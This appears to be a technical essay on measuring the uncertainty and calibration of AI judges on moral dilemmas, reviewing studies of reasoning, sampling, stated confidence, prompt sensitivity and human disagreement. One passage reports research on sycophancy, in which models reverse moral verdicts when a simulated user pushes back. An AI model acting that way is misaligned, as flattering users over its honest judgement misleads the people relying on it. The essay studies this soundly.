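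The evidence for calibration comes from labels made without reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic wrote 438 pairs of responses to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and decided which response in each pair was better. Just under half of the pairs were new and written to be harder, with many subtle cases of harm. Bai and colleagues found the judge's probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated" on questions of this kind. An open question like the daughter's has no agreed answer to check the judge against.

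A team could treat the majority view of a group of people as the correct answer, but this changes what calibration measures. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, describe a question that 60 percent of people label one way and 40 percent the other. A model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence has no calibration error on that question, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40 percent who disagree.

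### How reasoning sharpens the answer

A judge that reasons before answering bases its answer on the argument it has just written. Its doubt then shows up as variation in which side it argues for, and the probability of the final answer token doesn't reveal it. Suppose 55 percent of the arguments it might write about the dying father conclude that he should be told. The judge gives telling him a probability of 0.99 after one of those arguments and 0.01 after any other. A team that reads only one argument's probability will see one of these extremes, while the average over all possible arguments is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 0.55.

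Wang and colleagues measured this sharpening using the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities over its possible answers, on a scale where an even split between two opposite answers scores 0.5. When OpenAI's GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, the average fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

Their main proposal is to use the whole distribution of possible judgments instead of only the most likely one. Suppose a judge scoring responses from 1 to 9 gives response A a 0.6 probability of a 7 and 0.4 of an 8, and gives response B a 0.9 probability of a 7 and 0.1 of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but A has the higher mean, 7.4 against 7.1. The mean was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 tests. Using the mean requires access to the token probabilities but no extra runs. It helps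 little when the judge reasons before scoring, because almost all the probability is then on one score.

Whether a judge should skip the reasoning depends on how capable it is. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that several people had judged, Wang and colleagues calculated the mean squared error between a model's probability and the average human verdict. GPT-4o's error when choosing between two responses was 0.136 with reasoning and 0.101 without. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with reasoning, with an error of 0.126 against 0.135 and accuracy of 80.0 percent against 76.5, apparently because writing out the comparison helped the weaker model judge the pair.

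These were brief explanations from 2024 models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested newer models on material closer to moral argument. The models rated critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory, and the paper compared the resulting rankings with those of human experts. Qwen 3.6-27B had an error of 0.108 when it gave a rating immediately and 0.100 when it reasoned first, averaged over three attempts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the errors were 0.065 and 0.050. Reasoning helped the models rank critiques more accurately, but the test does not show whether it made their confidence more accurate.

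### Sampling several arguments

A team that wants both written reasoning and a measure of the judge's uncertainty can have the judge write several arguments and average the results. Bai and colleagues did this with five arguments per question on their test set and found a small gain in accuracy. Generating ten arguments for each order of the two answers, across all 182,831 of their comparisons, would require about 3.7 million arguments.

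Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the team counts verdicts, the standard error of the share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the judge's true rate of choosing A and n is the number of samples. With p at 0.55 and n at 10, this is 0.16. A judge that favours telling the father 55 percent of the time would, in about one run in eight, cast at least eight of its ten votes for one side. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 600 samples. Small samples can still be useful for estimating an average over a whole dataset, but they are a poor way to pick out the individual comparisons where the judge is evenly divided.

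The frequencies also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's output varies. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 turns a probability of 0.60 on a single answer token into a frequency of 0.64. Two teams using different temperatures can therefore get different soft labels from the same judge and prompt.

When a provider does not release log-probabilities, the usual substitute is repeated sampling. The test on philosophical critiques used this method for Opus 4.8, whose log-probabilities were not available. The researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning, asked for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. Averaging graded ratings usually keeps more information than counting votes, but it still takes eight runs to approximate what one run would provide with log-probabilities.

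### Asking the judge for a number

The cheapest method that works with any provider is to ask the judge how likely it is that A is better than B. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared these stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses from general chat, sorting the pairs into five groups by probability. The token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Where they averaged 0.98 for A, A was better in 61 percent of pairs. Where the stated probabilities averaged 0.88, A was better in 76 percent. Across the five groups, the average gap between the probability and how often A was better was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones.

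The stated probabilities did much worse in the middle of the range, where open moral questions are likely to fall. In groups where the stated probability averaged 0.29, 0.43 and 0.69, A won 41, 53 and 46 percent of the time. A team that treated 0.69 as moderate support for A would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right. These rates are approximate because there were 490 pairs in all, but they suggest that a stated probability between about 0.3 and 0.7 was little more informative than a coin toss.

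Small models' stated probabilities may not be useful. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. Entropy calculated from token probabilities separated their correct answers from their errors substantially better than stated confidence did. This is the opposite of Landesberg's ranking, so a team can't choose between the methods without testing them on its own judge.

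The two methods can also be combined. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model begins to write its confidence as "0." and the researchers read the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The confidence is then

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

where d runs from 0 to 9 and the added 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If the model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.5, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.2, c is 0.62. This reveals hesitation between digits that a single written number would hide, but it again requires log-probabilities.

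### Reasoning models as judges

In most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026, AI judges are overconfident, so it is risky to assume that the 2022 result for a pretrained model applies to them. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence is significantly higher than their accuracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to predict their own behaviour, cites studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

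*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison. It compares the judge's stated confidence, the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed, and a probe, which is a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct. The judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. The paper measures expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

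| Test set and judge | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, Llama 70B | 12.1 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| Human preferences, Qwen 32B | 19.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 70B | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| JudgeBench, Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

*Expected calibration error in percentage points, from Radharapu and colleagues; lower is better.*

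Sampling was not reliably better than asking the judge for a probability, despite using about ten times as much compute. On human preferences, it cut Qwen's error by more than half but nearly doubled Llama's. It tended to make Llama models overconfident and Qwen models underconfident, so the same share of votes can mean different things from different judges. Token probabilities did poorly in a separate test on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one correct response. Across seven judges, the chance that a correct verdict had a higher token probability than a wrong one ranged from 44 to 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

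Stated confidence looks very well calibrated on RewardBench mainly because the questions are easy. A judge that always claims to be 95 percent sure is perfectly calibrated on questions it gets right 95 percent of the time, even though its confidence never changes. Calibration on an easy test set is therefore weak evidence of calibration on hard comparisons, whether or not those have a right answer.

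The probe did best on the harder sets and needs only one run of the judge. But it requires access to the model's activations and a collection of verdicts already marked right or wrong. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work in domains without such marked verdicts. A team could train it on settled moral cases and apply it to the case of the dying father, but nobody could check its estimate.

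Results on factual questions give little reason to expect any of the methods to transfer well to moral questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and stated confidence had one of 0.21. Neither was reliable enough to use alone. Calibration can also depend heavily on how familiar the questions are. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found a calibration error under repeated sampling of 17.6 points on questions like those in the training data and 30.5 on other kinds. Extra training reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2, but the gap remained.

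A judge whose confidence matches its accuracy may still be poor at predicting when people disagree. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict how human annotators had divided over hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Where the annotators were sharply divided, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers predicted the split better than ordinary chat models in only 18 percent of matched tests. Prompting the ordinary models to reason usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself was not the cause. In a sample of cases the team read, the models trained on checkable answers mostly reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

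In 98 percent of tests on the divided cases, asking a model what share of people would choose each label also predicted the split better than counting ten sampled answers. A team that wants to know how people would divide over telling the father should therefore ask the judge for that share, and keep it separate from the judge's confidence in its own verdict.

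## Separating prompt noise from stable uncertainty

Any of these methods can return 0.50 in the dying father case, and the team still has to find out whether that figure depends on the wording of the request or the order of the responses. To test this, the team writes several requests that mean the same thing, shows the judge the two responses in both orders with each one, and records its probability every time. Six wordings and two orders make twelve versions of one comparison.

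### Uncertainty within a version and between versions

Let pᵢ be the probability that telling the father is better in version i, and p̄ the average over all n versions. The average is the soft label, and its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ) + D

The sum is the average entropy within a version, which measures how undecided the judge is for a fixed wording and order. D, the remainder, comes from differences between versions. It is zero if every version gives the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

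Suppose one judge gives a probability of 0.5 in all twelve versions of the prompt. Each version has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the average, so all the uncertainty is within versions and none is between them. Another judge gives 0.9 in six versions and 0.1 in the other six. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits between versions. Both judges produce the same soft label, so a reward model would learn the same thing from either. But the first judge is uncertain under every phrasing, while the second gives fairly confident answers that change with the phrasing.

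In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar split using variance, and measure prompt sensitivity as the share of total variance that lies between paraphrases. The same ratio calculated from the entropies above is 0 for the steady judge and 0.53 for the other. They also found that, on trivia questions with checkable answers, spreading a model's answers over several paraphrases showed when the model was wrong more reliably than repeating one wording, without reducing accuracy.

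Estimating the probabilities by sampling requires several verdicts per version. The entropy estimated from a single verdict is always zero, so all of the steady judge's uncertainty would be counted in D. Even with ten verdicts per version, D would average about 0.07 bits for that judge, although its true value is zero. Using log-probabilities instead of sampling avoids this problem.

The split also depends on which versions the team writes. If one version asks which advice is kinder tonight and another asks which is kinder in the long run, D measures an ambiguity in the principle. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes the between-version part to ambiguity when the variants are different interpretations of an input. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) points out that an ambiguous prompt can also spread a model's output across several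 interpretations, which raises the entropy within a version.

Rewording the principle itself is especially risky, so it is safer to keep it fixed and vary the request around it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) rewrote 5,043 of the rubrics it used to score models' moral reasoning. Three strong models' average score on those rubrics rose from 58.5 to 96.3, while their average on 6,407 unchanged rubrics went from 87.0 to 86.8. The paper attributes the rise to removing obstacles in the wording. But a rise that large could also mean that some rubrics became easier to satisfy, as may have happened with the reworded rule on torture.

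No known prompt style avoids the problem either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 judge prompts for features of their phrasing and tested whether these predicted how well different models agreed. The judge's assigned role, the instruction's syntax, the presentation of the criteria, the choice of verb and the prompt's length all failed to predict agreement.

### A fixed letter that looks like an even split

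A judge that always answers "B", regardless of the responses' content, assigns telling a probability of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The split then gives 0 bits within versions and 1 bit between them, which reveals the problem. But if the team first averages the two orders of each wording, every wording shows 0.5 and the judge looks exactly like the steady one. The two orders therefore have to enter the formula as separate versions.

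Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this happens in practice. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which no rule settles the choice, 20 times in each order, and asked for a single letter. Claude Opus 4.8, reached through Anthropic's subscription client, most often chose the same letter in both orders on 11 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. A model choosing at random would do so on about 34 percent of dilemmas, and both models were clearly above that. On one dilemma, Opus answered "B" all 40 times, so each option's average was exactly 0.50.

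When the team let the models reason, the share of locked dilemmas fell to 22 percent for both models. DeepSeek's average distance from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values. They claim only that the earlier near-even averages reflected the models' choice of answer letter rather than their values. They recommend reporting the share of locked items next to any measure of how decided a model is, and not interpreting a low score until locking has been ruled out. Locking depends on the client as well as the prompt, since Opus was locked on fewer dilemmas through the ordinary programming interface even without reasoning.

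### What MoralChoice found

The best-known use of the entropy split on moral questions is in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), in which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 language models a survey called MoralChoice. It has 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and draws on ten rules of common morality such as "do not kill". In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian rather than accelerating and hitting them. Three annotators checked each of these, and the team removed any that the majority found ambiguous. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, there are objections to both actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The team wrote 100 of these by hand, used a model to generate more, and reviewed the results itself.

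Every model answered each scenario in six forms, made from three templates with the two actions listed in both orders. The templates were prompts to choose A or B, to repeat the preferred action, or to compare the two actions. The team drew ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. It calculated the average entropy within a form and a consistency score, which is 1 minus D. If a model gave no valid answer in some form, the team set the probability of each action to 0.5, so a persistent refusal counted as a full bit of uncertainty.

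On the clear scenarios, most models put most of their probability on the common-sense action. Six small models were much less certain on average, for two reasons. Three from OpenAI were confident within each form but changed their answers with the template and the order. Three from Google and the BigScience project were consistent across forms but uncertain in all of them. Since people find these scenarios easy, stable uncertainty of this second kind can reflect a weak model rather than a hard question.

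Most models were uncertain on the ambiguous scenarios, as the team had expected, but a group of larger models was not. Their average entropy was about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely with one another, with correlations of at least 0.75, and all four strongly preferred to refuse the dying mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences had given these models a leaning that carried over to dilemmas, in which case a confident verdict is poor evidence that a question is settled.

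Decisive models have since become normal. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below one half, and at most companies this median was lower in newer models than in older ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether ambiguity makes models less consistent. In the 2023 survey, consistency scores were nearly the same for clear and ambiguous scenarios. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine later models on thirteen datasets, including MoralChoice, and reports that changes to the prompt disturbed answers most when the questions were challenging. Larger studies from 2026 suggest the same.

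### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A test for prompt noise needs changes to the prompt that shouldn't affect the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer deliberately made changes that might reasonably affect it. They spelled out the good that breaking a rule would do, described the suffering it would relieve, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. For most models, each kind of change made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

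People also changed their judgments when these details changed. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, closeness raised support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, suffering by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3. Most models responded most strongly to consequences. A judge that changes its verdict because a stranger has been replaced by a son may be responding to a moral reason, so such edits do not belong in a test for noise. Even a careless paraphrase that turns "her father" into "her beloved father" could raise D for a good reason.

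Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed texts or images with no bearing on the choice before moral questions. The 30 short texts and 30 images were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and an unpleasant text might describe a foul smell. On the clear MoralChoice scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, would follow the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Most of that drop came from adding any text at all, because the largest gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was only a little over 10 points. Images had much weaker effects. In several of the tests, the distractors had no significant effect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the largest of the models.

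Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. One model reasoned that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so affected what they would do. That makes sense as a forecast of behaviour, but not as moral advice. It also shows how hard it is to guarantee that any detail is irrelevant, which Shaw and colleagues acknowledge.

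*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result with some of the same texts, but on a different measure. The team asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractors, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. A separate model turned the lists into vectors so that the team could compare their meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content was largely stable. A very small model scored near or below the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

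A judge that identifies the same features each time can still change its verdict. It might list honesty and kindness every time it sees the case of the dying father but weigh them differently when the wording changes. Kilov and colleagues also note that a model could pass by producing the same generic list for every case. Their method could still help locate the problem, because if the list stays the same while the verdict changes, the instability lies in the weighing.

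### Why closely balanced cases tip easily

Instability can itself be a sign that a case is close, because a small change in the prompt is enough to change the judge's verdict on a close case. D may therefore include some real uncertainty, although we have so far treated it as noise and only the rest as real uncertainty.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provide the most detailed evidence. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked four models who was at fault. Another model rewrote the dilemmas in ways meant to preserve the conflict. In a smaller sample, the team left the dilemmas alone and changed the instructions.

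| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

*Average over four models, from van Nuenen and Sachdeva.*

For comparison, three runs on an unchanged dilemma did not all agree 8.3 percent of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than ordinary randomness. Trivial edits probably do have a small effect of their own, because one new run would differ from the majority of three less often than three runs would fail to be unanimous. Point of view and instructions have far larger effects.

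Verdicts changed more often on dilemmas where the models were already unsure. The team measured each model's entropy over 14 runs and compared verdicts on the edited versions with those from a separate run, so that chance variation in one run could not inflate both measures. The correlation between entropy and the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 to 0.49. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Part of this gap may reflect how common each verdict is, since blaming the other person was the most common verdict and the one that changed verdicts most often switched to.

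Pushback from a user has a similar effect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models 240 short moral vignettes, recorded how often each model's answers split, and then had a simulated user disagree. They measured the effect as the rate at which answers changed after the disagreement minus the rate at which they changed without it. Pooled over ten of the models, the effect of a fairly confident contrary opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on vignettes where the model's answers had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten most divided vignettes and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones.

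In the three models that opinions moved most, unanimous vignettes accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. Opinions did not move Claude Opus 5, even on vignettes where its own answers were divided. Close verdicts are easier to overturn, but they are not unstable under every kind of pressure, and verdicts that are not close can also be unstable.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the pattern. A judge at 0.50 has a score gap d of 0, and a judge at 0.98 has a gap of 3.9. Suppose an irrelevant phrase shifts either judge's gap by 1, up or down. The judge at 0.50 moves to 0.73 or 0.27, so its verdict depends on the phrase. The judge at 0.98 moves to 0.99 or 0.95, so its verdict stays the same and a count of verdicts would miss the shift.

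### What could tell noise from a close case

A team can therefore run the same twelve versions on a few hundred cases where the answer is clear, measure how far each version moves d, and compare the results with those for the daughter's question. In the invented example, where the judge alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, the versions move d by 2.2 in each direction. If they move d as far on clear cases, a judge at 0.98 will fall to about 0.84 in the less favourable versions. Its verdict will stay the same, but its probability will show the noise. The judge is then noisy in general, and the daughter's question may also be close, because its average gap is near zero.

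If the judge's verdicts on clear cases barely change between prompt versions, general noise can't explain the swing in this comparison. The wording affects this comparison in particular, perhaps because the versions suggest different readings of kindness. If the judge also reverses its verdicts on clear cases, as the distractors could make small models do, its 0.50 on a hard case is very weak evidence of stable uncertainty.

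This control requires log-probabilities, because ten sampled verdicts cannot reliably distinguish 0.98 from 0.84. It also requires more versions than a team might expect. When twelve versions swing by 2.2 in log-odds in each direction, a 95 percent confidence interval for their midpoint runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the judge might lean clearly towards telling or towards silence under a fuller range of wordings.

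The direction of the swings can also be informative. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) model inconsistent choices as a mixture of several internally consistent rankings instead of as noise around one ranking. The same idea could apply to prompt wordings. If, across many conflicts between honesty and kindness, one wording regularly leads the judge to side with honesty and another with kindness, each wording may be selecting a coherent way of weighing the two. Swings that follow no pattern look more like noise, but they aren't conclusive evidence of it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how a person forced to choose between incomparable options may use a secondary, partly random criterion, and so choose differently the next time.

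Agreement between models about which cases are difficult can also help separate prompt noise from stable uncertainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three models and marked where it rechecked a conclusion or considered an alternative. When one model did this on a dilemma, the others did too 85 percent of the time. Dilemmas that prompted rechecking under all three sets of instructions received the same verdict across those instructions only 38 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for dilemmas with no rechecking. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the dilemmas and not from the quirks of one model, although models with similar training could share the same blind spots.

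### Turning small improvements into a test

If the 0.50 remains after all of this, the team can try the small-improvement test. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options, since they too reduce their aims to a single score. Wang accepts that this argument does not apply directly to language models, which can say that a choice is hard. The nearest experiment is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models' economic choices were complete, meaning that a model could rank any two options or treat them as equal. Most models had nearly perfect scores. Nobody appears to have published a small-improvement test of an AI judge's moral verdicts, so the following design is a proposal.

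The team takes A+, the version of A with the added sentence about the brother being unhurt, and asks the judge to compare A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B, using the same twelve versions each time. It converts each average probability into a gap d and calculates how much of the improvement carries over to the comparison with B:

r = (d(A+, B) − d(A, B)) / d(A+, A)

If a judge prefers A+ to A with probability 0.90 and is evenly split between A and B, a single Bradley-Terry scale implies that it should also prefer A+ to B with probability 0.90. In that case, r is 1. If the probability of preferring A+ to B stays at 0.50, r is 0, and if it is 0.62, r is about 0.22.

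The most serious weakness is that a judge with an ordinary ranking could still produce an r well below 1. A and A+ are nearly identical, so the judge can see exactly what changed and may be almost certain that A+ is better, however small the improvement. A and B differ in many ways, and the added sentence is easily lost among those differences. The team needs a baseline from pairs that differ in style but plausibly have equal value, such as two correct explanations of the same fact. Only an r clearly below that baseline would suggest anything special about the moral comparison.

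Length can distort the result in the other direction. Kilov and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of AI judges, and A+ is longer than A. A second variant of A, with an equally long but useless sentence added, would show how much of the movement comes from length. The team should also improve B, because a judge that responds to improvements in only one answer is probably responding to something other than value.

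If a judge always picks the same letter when comparing A with B, improving A to A+ would not change its probabilities, and it would look like a judge that finds the options incomparable. It might still prefer A+ to A in both orders, because that comparison is easy, so the team has to check for this letter bias on the comparison with B itself. A large enough improvement should make A+ win even if A and B are hard to compare, so the team should try several sizes and see where the probability begins to change.

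Without log-probabilities, detecting a move from 0.50 to 0.60 with 80 percent power takes nearly 400 sampled verdicts for each of the two comparisons with B. That is too many for every comparison in a training set, but feasible for a few dozen that the team has already checked for noise. Even then, a probability that doesn't move could come from divided credence.

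## Checking judge confidence against human moral disagreement

The tests so far compare the judge with itself, but a team can also compare it with people. If many people read the two responses to the daughter and half prefer each, a judge at 0.50 is at least unsure about something that divides people. If 95 percent of them favour telling the father, the judge's 0.50 is more likely to come from a weakness of the judge. The team needs hundreds of these comparisons to find out whether the judge is least certain where people are most divided.

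### What to compute

For each comparison, let q be the share of people who prefer response A and p the judge's probability for A, averaged over wordings and orders. The team can calculate the rank correlation between human entropy H(q) and judge entropy H(p) across all comparisons. It can also measure the distance between the human and judge distributions, most simply as |p − q|, or with Jensen-Shannon divergence. Cross-entropy can also be used to compare them, and it heavily penalises a judge that is nearly certain of an answer many people reject.

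Suppose 95, 75 and 55 percent of people prefer A in three comparisons, and the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 each time. It picks the majority's response every time, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But the gap between its confidence and the share of people who prefer A grows from 0 to 0.20 to 0.40. Accuracy doesn't show that the judge is just as confident when people are split, because a 55 percent majority counts the same as a 95 percent majority.

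A team needs both average distance and rank correlation, because distance alone doesn't show whether a judge can tell the cases apart. In this example, a judge that returned 0.50 for everything would have an average distance of 0.25, not much worse than the confident judge's 0.20. Dividing every score gap d by the same constant softens all of a judge's answers and can bring them closer to the human shares, but it can't improve the rank correlation because the order of the entropies stays the same. Rank correlation alone isn't enough either, since it ignores direction and a judge at 0.20 has the same entropy as people at 0.80.

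The check also needs enough people. If a population is evenly divided, three people drawn from it will all agree 25 percent of the time. If it is split 80 to 20, they will all agree 52 percent of the time. A panel of three can barely distinguish the two populations, so a weak correlation between judge confidence and human disagreement may reflect the small panel rather than the judge.

### Decisive models, divided people

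In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, models that often matched the human preference could still give probabilities far from the human shares. In 60 percent of the survey's 20 scenarios, between 30 and 70 percent of people would break the moral rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models gave probabilities in that range in at most 20 percent of scenarios. GPT-4o mini matched the human preference most often, in 65 percent of scenarios, but had a cross-entropy of 2.80. Llama 2 7B matched it in only 30 percent and had the lowest cross-entropy of all 22 models, 0.74. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that always answered 0.50 would have scored 0.69, better than all 22 models. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the uncertainty of small models like Llama 2 7B to random noise, because these models agreed poorly with people.

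*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, using 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts, and the researchers asked ten models for the same number. The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. The gap was small where people nearly all agreed, but for the GPT models it reached about 34 points where people were most divided. On those dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

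Part of that increase is sampling error. Two evenly divided groups of 32 would differ by about 10 points on average even if they came from the same population. The rest may arise because the models rarely consider what persuades the minority, which would leave them little reason to be unsure. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of all the values mentioned in the models' written reasons, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of theirs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* likewise reports that models give a single recommendation where people persistently disagree.

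Research outside ethics also finds a weak link between model uncertainty and human disagreement. For emotions in short texts, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports rank correlations between human and model entropy of 0.20 to 0.24 for four general-purpose models, and 0.47 for a smaller model trained on the human labels. For images, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55. For content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that the strength of the link varied between datasets.

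*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), however, reports that models asked about a judge's legal philosophy were less certain on questions where three human annotators agreed less. The models could answer "unknown" or "hard to say", which may have helped, since a model that has to pick a side can only show doubt through its probabilities.

### What happens when the model is a judge

Most of these studies asked models for their own verdict on a dilemma, but an AI judge compares two finished responses. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found that models are much more decisive when judging than when answering directly. They gave five models questions on which people disagree. When answering directly, a model could take a side or call the matter debatable. When judging, it read a short argument for each side and either compared the two, with a tie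 allowed, or scored each from 0 to 10. One set contained 43 moral dilemmas, each answered by 25 people, no more than 70 percent of whom chose the same answer.

| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two arguments | Scoring each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 21% |

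*Neutral answers or ties on 43 moral dilemmas, from Radharapu and colleagues.*

Constitutional AI uses direct comparison, which produced the fewest ties for four of the five models. A model's balanced answers to users are therefore poor evidence that it will be balanced as a judge.

The figures do not show that the judges thought the dilemmas were settled. Their instructions mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and the transcripts suggest they gave most weight to reasoning and presentation. A judge could regard the father's case as open and still prefer the better-argued response. Ties between separate scores are also hard to interpret, because the judges gave most arguments high marks on a coarse scale. The benchmark contains only disputed questions, so it can't show whether judges declare more ties on those than on settled ones.

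### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison earlier, with models from 2024. It used two datasets of chatbot responses: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

An AI judge was less likely to pick a winner when people saw little difference between two responses, but not when they strongly disagreed about which was better. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73 percent of the pairs where people agreed on one, 76 percent of the pairs where different people strongly preferred opposite responses, and 43 percent of the pairs that most annotators called a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 65, 65 and 52 percent, respectively.

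Reward models that give each response a single score also failed to detect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicated that people disagreed about them. They measured how often a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair people agreed on. Guessing would get 50 percent. The single-score models got 40 to 49 percent, and training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. Zhang and colleagues' own reward models, which predict the spread of people's ratings of a response, reached 58 to 65 percent. A team could use these models to flag disputed pairs for review or removal, but would still miss many.

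Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement in a sample of disputed pairs, and a pair could have more than one. The most common was length, a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was a factor in 20 and 32 percent, respectively, and an underspecified request in 20 and 22 percent. Whether to comply with a request or refuse it was a factor in only about 5 percent.

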